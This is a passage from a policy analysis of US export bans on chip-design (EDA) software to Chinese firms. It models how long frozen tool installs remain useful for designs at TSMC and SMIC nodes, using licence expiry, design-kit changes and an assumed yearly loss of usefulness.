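There is strong evidence that a ban makes the affected customers adopt Chinese tools, because Huawei did so and companies with access mostly didn't. The evidence that a ban makes those tools good sooner is weaker, since Huawei had a large budget and a strong motive and still took seven years to connect a Chinese flow on one project. Faster adoption may be acceptable if the policy aims to slow Chinese accelerators over the next two or three years, but probably not if it aims to keep China dependent into the 2030s.

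By this reasoning, the 40-day restriction in 2025 was a poor way either to slow Chinese chip design or to keep customers from switching to other vendors. It showed every Chinese designer that access could end within days, but ended too soon to delay many chips. A permanent ban would at least have made current designs harder, and uninterrupted supply would have given customers less reason to try Empyrean or UniVista.

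## How fast a frozen install loses its usefulness

Smaller companies are unlikely to replace their American tools faster than Huawei did, so a designer that loses updates has to rely on its existing software for several years. The software's usefulness depends on whether it can still produce a working accelerator and how far its owner falls behind a rival with current tools. A team can take twice as long as its rival and still finish a chip, but it will have nothing to send to the foundry if its layout checker stops working a month before tape-out.

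### Published estimates

Published estimates of how long a cut-off designer can continue range from about a month to ten years, mainly because they assume different endpoints. Six months after the US listed Huawei, Stewart Randall, a consultant to Western technology companies in East Asia, wrote in TechNode (November 2019) that HiSilicon would probably keep releasing chips through 2020 because its engineers had the tools and knew how to use them. He expected its designs to come out more slowly and fall behind if the cut-off lasted. HiSilicon did deliver a 5nm phone processor in 2020, but it lost access to TSMC soon afterwards, which makes the rest of his forecast hard to check.

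Fuller (2020), in *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face*, expected Huawei's lawful use of the tools to end when its contracts did. An industry source had told him the contracts lasted one year and the US had rejected every vendor's application for an export licence. Two other contacts said contract lengths in China varied by vendor. If the first source was right, Huawei's ordinary software licences had all expired by May 2020. In that case, only an exceptional purchase, such as the ten-year licences a former employee described to DIGITIMES, could have kept its use of American tools lawful until 2023.

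Fuller also thought Chinese replacements were very unlikely to succeed within five years. He was roughly right about that, but too pessimistic in expecting that Huawei would be unable to design chips effectively without the American tools. Huawei's 7nm phone processor went on sale in 2023, three years before a Chinese tool chain first succeeded on a real project. Kleinhans (2022) thought Chinese competitors to the most advanced tools were highly unlikely to emerge this decade. If so, a designer cut off in 2025 would have needed its old software to last at least five years to stay at the cutting edge.

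Richardson and Aarne describe roughly monthly kit updates, which imply the shortest estimate. If every update required new software, a frozen install would fail within weeks. Most updates probably don't require it, so this is a lower limit that few designers would experience.

Randall returned to the subject in TechNode (2025), where he expected maintenance and updates to continue until each customer's contract ended. In fact, the May 2025 letters prohibited both immediately (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). More usefully, he wrote that Huawei's Kirin and Ascend chips and Cambricon's Siyuan chips still relied on imported design tools. Huawei had then been on the Entity List for six years and Cambricon for two and a half. Randall gave no source, and the companies' copies of the tools may not have been lawful.

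Two other accounts link the damage to the process node but don't estimate how long a frozen install stays useful. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. ban on EDA software hits Chinese tech companies hard* cites a Financial Times report that losing updates and support would hurt designs meant for manufacture in Taiwan. TrendForce's *China’s EDA Self-Sufficiency Tops 10% in 2024* (2025) predicted that a full ban would slow development of China's next processors and AI chips but speed up the switch to Chinese tools at mature nodes.

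| Source | Date | Process | How long a designer can continue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNode | November 2019 | HiSilicon's designs at the time | Through 2020, then more slowly | Conversations with clients |
| Fuller | 2020 | Any | Until contracts end: one year for Huawei, often three elsewhere | Anonymous interviews |
| DIGITIMES | October 2023 | 7nm | Ten years, to 2029 | One former employee |
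| Richardson and Aarne | After Huawei's 2023 chip | Any with a changing kit | Weeks to three months, if taken literally | Claims by four Chinese writers |
| TechNode | July 2025 | Any | Until each contract ends | Industry knowledge |

### A simple model

A short formula can combine these different endings:

U(t) = L(t) × K(t) × (1 − d)^t

*t* is the number of years since the cut-off. *L* is 1 while the licence runs and 0 afterwards. *K* is 1 while the tools work with the foundry's kit and 0 once they don't. *d* is the share of the remaining usefulness that the designer loses each year to unfixed bugs, the lack of help from vendor engineers and missing optimisation.

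U compares a team with an identical team that has current tools and full support. If U is 0.8, a design that would take the supported team 18 months takes the first team 18 ÷ 0.8 = 22.5 months. L × K shows whether the designer can produce a working accelerator at all, and (1 − d)^t shows how far it lags. The half-life, the time until half the usefulness is gone, is ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − d).

| Assumed yearly loss, d | Half-life | Time for an 18-month design at the pace reached after two years |
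|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 22 months |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 28 months |
| 40% | 1.4 years | 50 months |

All three rates are assumptions, but prices give some idea of which are realistic. Kundojjala and colleagues describe a customer whose $10 million contract from 2020 renews at $12–14 million in 2025, an increase of about 4–7% a year, for the same number of engineers but with upgraded tools and AI features. If prices tracked usefulness, a tool without upgrades would fall behind at roughly that rate. However, some of the increase probably reflects customers' lack of alternatives, and some of the benefit of better tools isn't reflected in the price. The comparison also leaves out the effects of unfixed bugs and lost help, because the customer had support throughout. Including those, 10% a year seems reasonable for a mature process.

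AI may have raised the rate. IT之家 quoted Synopsys's Ravi Subramanian as saying that customers now need each design in under a year and have more designs under way. If a supported team cuts its design time from 18 months to 12 over two years while a team with old tools stays at 18, the frozen install loses about 18% of its usefulness a year from this alone, or 13% if the change takes three years. Subramanian was describing what customers need, not what they have achieved, and his company sells the tools meant to meet that need. A rate of 20% is plausible for the next few years but too high for most of the period before 2025.

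Huawei's record provides a rough check on the highest rate. If HiSilicon designed the Kirin 9000S with tools four years out of date, it needed about 1.5 times as much work as a supported team at a yearly loss of 10%, 2.4 times at 20%, and nearly eight times at 40%. Huawei could have doubled its effort, but an eightfold increase is hard to believe for a phone processor. A yearly loss of 40% is therefore probably too high for a process that the tools already supported, unless Huawei had replaced much of its software by then.

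### Licences that end before the chip is finished

A ban on updates usually comes with a ban on renewals. During the 2025 restriction, Chinese customers couldn't renew their software keys, according to Securities Times (2025). A design company that can't renew has to finish its work before its existing licence ends.

Finishing a chip design before the licence expires is harder than the average of 12 to 18 months left on a two- or three-year contract suggests. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that a complete design at 7nm, 5nm or 3nm takes 12 to 24 months, with 8 to 15 of them for verification and 4 to 7 for implementation, the stage that turns the logic into a layout. The table shows what share of customers could finish before their licences expired if contract end dates were evenly spread.

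| Contract length | Seven months of work left | New 12-month project | New 18-month project | New 24-month project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two years | 71% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Three years | 81% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

Most customers could finish a project that had already reached implementation. But no customer with a one-year contract could lawfully finish a new accelerator started on the day of the cut-off, even if the tools still worked perfectly.

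A designer that buys from several vendors has even less time. Two chip design experts told Fuller that the best practice was to use tools from all three major vendors. If a designer has three separate three-year contracts that end at unrelated dates, the first will expire in nine months on average, compared with 18 months for a single contract. A second simulator can replace an expired one, but few foundries accept a substitute for Calibre. Designers who fear a ban can reduce this risk by renewing their contracts early.

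In the model, L covers only lawful use. Fuller thought that Huawei could hack the licence keys with the right technical help, and that vendors might choose to ignore the hacking because they would lose more if Huawei built up a competitor. For a designer willing to hack the keys, the expiry date no longer matters, and only the fit with the foundry and the yearly loss do.

### A new node at TSMC

On a new TSMC-class node, the process design kit is still changing when designers start work. If the kit is revised monthly and one revision in 12 requires newer software, a frozen install stays compatible for about a year on average. The chance that it is still compatible after *t* years is e^(−*t*), or 37% after one year. The average falls to six months if one revision in six requires newer software, and rises to two years if only one in 24 does.

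At an average of one mismatch a year, a customer that has just signed a three-year contract has a 95% chance of losing compatibility before the licence ends. Many customers will be partway through their contracts. If end dates are evenly spread, 68% of customers with three-year contracts would lose compatibility before their licences end, compared with 57% of those with two-year contracts and 37% of those with one-year contracts.

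A yearly loss of 40% is a harsh assumption, but it is easier to defend here than on an old process, because the team faces unfamiliar bugs without vendor engineers. At that rate, the team works at 60% of a supported team's speed after one year. A project started on the day of the cut-off would be far from complete when the kit was likely to change. An install frozen at this stage is therefore useful for finishing a well-advanced design, but a poor basis for starting one.

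HiSilicon completed a 5nm phone processor after working for up to a year without updates, which suggests that the longer end of the range is possible. A tool would have a 61% chance of lasting a year if mismatches came every two years on average, but a 14% chance if they came every six months. This is a single success, though, and TSMC's design kit may already have been close to final when the cut-off began.

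Few Chinese accelerator designers are in this position now, because US rules restrict both their access to GAAFET tools and what TSMC may make for them. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware, the 2025 restriction would affect companies including Xiaomi, Lenovo and Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. For a company with a phone processor at TSMC, six months to two years is a reasonable estimate of how long a frozen install stays useful.

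### SMIC's N+2 process

SMIC's N+2 is a 7nm-class process in the same family as processes the American tools supported before 2019. If its process design kit now changes every three months and one revision in 50 requires newer software, the installed tools will continue to work with the kit for 12.5 years on average. If customers have three-year licences with expiry dates spread evenly, almost nine in ten would see their licence expire before a kit revision made their tools outdated.

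A designer on N+2 with an ordinary contract can therefore keep working for between a few weeks and three years, depending on when it last renewed. If the story about Huawei's ten-year licences is true, HiSilicon can continue until 2029. The owner of a perpetual licence could continue for more than a decade, but if its team lost 10% of its speed each year relative to a supported team, it would work at only 35% of the supported team's speed after ten years.

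It is unclear whether Chinese tools could take over when a licence on N+2 ends. Sources quoted by Tom's Hardware considered them good enough for 7nm and older nodes. But Randall wrote in a 2025 article that Empyrean and Primarius covered only part of the design process at 7nm, and that the Chinese tools that had passed customers' trials were mostly for analogue chips or mature nodes. Empyrean's later acquisitions support his view.

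Switching also takes time, even if the new tools are good. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, when two chip companies merge and settle on one vendor, they phase out the other vendor's contract over two to three years because teams can't change tools mid-project. Those companies move between mature American products with full support. A Chinese designer with less than two years left on its licence would have to start moving to Chinese tools on the day of the cut-off, and might still not finish before the licence expired.

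### SMIC's next process

When the design kit for a new SMIC process arrives, a designer can move to that process only if its old tools can handle the kit. Since 2021, SMIC has brought a new 7nm-class process to market about every two years. At that pace, products on the successor to N+3 would appear around the beginning of 2028. Since a design takes one to two years, some teams would have to start designing for it by 2027.

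Software from 2019 may fail this test immediately, while a copy last updated in December 2026 would probably pass, since SMIC's own software may be older. If the tools pass, the licence is likely to end before they become outdated, as on N+2. The useful life therefore varies unusually widely, from none to about three years.

A yearly loss of 20% seems about right for this case. As at TSMC, the team has to learn a new process without vendor engineers, but a rival with current software also gets little help from American vendors with SMIC's process. After three years, the team would work at about half the rival's speed.

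Software that fails the test still has some use, because the designer can stay on the older process. A designer stuck on N+2 could still make an accelerator, but judging by Huawei's phone chips, it would need about 28% more silicon for a processor core than a competitor on N+3, which is a serious handicap when SMIC's wafers are scarce.

| Target process | Assumed yearly loss | Useful life | What ends it | Which usually comes first |
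|---|---|---|---|---|
| New TSMC-class node | 40% | Six months to two years | A kit revision that needs newer tools | Mismatch, except with one-year contracts |
| SMIC N+2 | 10% | A few weeks to three years; longer with unusual licences | The licence runs out | Expiry |
| SMIC's next process | 20% | Zero to three years | The tools can't handle the new kit, or the licence runs out | Mismatch at the start, otherwise expiry |

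### Which inputs matter most

To compare the inputs, one can add up U over the whole time the software works. A year at U = 0.8 counts as 0.8 years of fully supported work.

| Years until expiry or mismatch | Total at a 10% yearly loss | At 20% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

With only one year left, the yearly loss matters little. Reducing it from 40% to 10% adds about a fifth to the total, while extending the software's life from one year to three at least doubles the total in nearly every case and almost triples it at a 10% loss. Over ten years, the same reduction more than triples the total. Better scripts, hired engineers and AI agents, which reduce the yearly loss, are therefore most valuable to a designer like HiSilicon, if it really has a ten-year licence. A start-up with a year left on its contract would gain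 more from a renewal.

The most important unknown differs by process. For TSMC's processes, it is the share of design kit revisions that require newer software, which foundries don't publish. For SMIC's N+2, it is the date on the contract, though the customer and the vendor know it. For SMIC's next process, it is whether SMIC will be willing to support old tools.

The model treats a whole set of tools as one product, so it has their usefulness ending too abruptly. If only the layout checker stops working, the team can continue verification, which takes about 65% of design time. It could also start a new project in the hope of finding another checker within a year. The yearly loss is also unlikely to stay constant. It may be low for a tool whose bugs the team has learned to avoid, then jump when rivals get an unusually good release.

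### Process changes and the calendar

The cases suggest that an old tool loses its usefulness more because the target process changes than because time passes. The best evidence is that tools from 2019 were probably still sufficient for N+2 four years later, in 2023. A copy from 2022 would have been useless for production designs on TSMC's N2 within three years, because vendors hadn't finished the tools for that node in 2022.

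Cadence's 2025 annual report supports the inference only in part. The company says that rapid advances in manufacturing add to demand for its products, but it calls the growing complexity of chips and systems a fundamental driver, which can increase even when the manufacturing process stays the same.

Licences are the clearest exception, since they expire on a fixed date whether or not the process has changed. On N+2, a designer is most likely to lose lawful use of the software because the vendor cannot renew the licence, and the missing updates will have done comparatively little harm by then. Analysts who credit an export ban's effect to updates and support may therefore be combining two separate restrictions, since the bar on renewal would work even if the vendor never released another version.

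### How fabrication controls weaken the update ban

US controls on chipmaking equipment and foundry services keep most Chinese accelerator designers at SMIC, where processes change more slowly than at TSMC, so they can do without updates more easily. Under the assumptions above, a designer with a new three-year licence would keep compatible tools for an average of about 11 months at a new TSMC node, but about two years and eight months on SMIC's N+2. With a perpetual licence, the average would be one year at the TSMC node and 12.5 years on N+2.

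The two kinds of control therefore overlap. If the US has already kept a designer away from new nodes, withholding software releases for those nodes does no further harm. Withholding them would matter again if the designer regained access to TSMC, through an export licence or a change in the rules, or if SMIC began to introduce new processes faster, so it serves as a backup if the fabrication controls fail. Refusing to renew software licences doesn't lose its effect when a designer is cut off from new nodes, because a designer using SMIC's N+2 process needs a valid licence as much as one using TSMC.

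But fabrication controls also slow the development of Chinese replacements for American tools by keeping Chinese foundries behind, so designers have to rely on their old copies for longer. TrendForce pointed out that Chinese vendors find it hard to develop advanced tools because they have little access to advanced production. Fuller argued in 2020 that Chinese vendors, unlike the three big vendors, get access to a leading foundry's new process only once it is finished. This disadvantage is probably smaller at SMIC, where the Chinese vendors have the better access.

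The controls also reduce the penalty for falling behind. In an open market, a delay can be very expensive. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that finishing six months earlier is worth more than $100 million for a $200 million product. But a Chinese accelerator faces less competition at home because US rules limit what its customers can buy. Morrison Foerster explain that, under the November 2026 rule, an exporter also needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will supply computing power above a set threshold to companies based in China. A customer that can't buy or rent the best American chips is more likely to accept a Chinese one that arrives a year late.

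### Why standing still is not realistic

Stacked logic can make old tools inadequate even if the node stays the same. The argument that SMIC's customers need few updates assumes that they will keep making similar chips on similar processes, which Huawei doesn't plan to do. It aims for chips equivalent to 1.4nm by 2031, according to Cao, and intends to get much of the way there by stacking dies. TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* calls the progress of Chinese EDA companies the biggest unknown in this plan.

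This is a good objection to the idea that old software will always be adequate for N+2 or N+3. It is a weaker argument that withholding American updates is powerful, because the vendors can't freely match those updates to SMIC's processes. An unlisted Chinese designer would still benefit from current American tools for planning a package or analysing heat, but would itself have to do much of the work of matching the tools to SMIC's processes.

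Growing chip complexity is likely to hurt an old install most in verification. Kundojjala and colleagues say that the effort needed to verify a chip grows by more than 15% a year, and that every new standard for memory or chip-to-chip links adds to it. At 15%, the workload doubles in about five years. A designer can run an old simulator on more servers, but the designer's emulation capacity is fixed. Meanwhile, a rival gets faster tools. Cadence says that verification technology it acquired in 2025 can cut some cycles from weeks to days, although this is also a seller's figure.

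American vendors can improve verification without SMIC's help, so a designer at SMIC would miss verification updates most. These updates are also among the easiest to replace, because Chinese simulators are relatively advanced and AI agents can operate old programs. The yearly loss of usefulness on N+2 might stay near 10% if Chinese substitutes keep up, but could reach 30% if they don't. At 30%, the tools would lose half their usefulness in 1.9 years, before a new three-year licence ended, even if the designer never changed its process.
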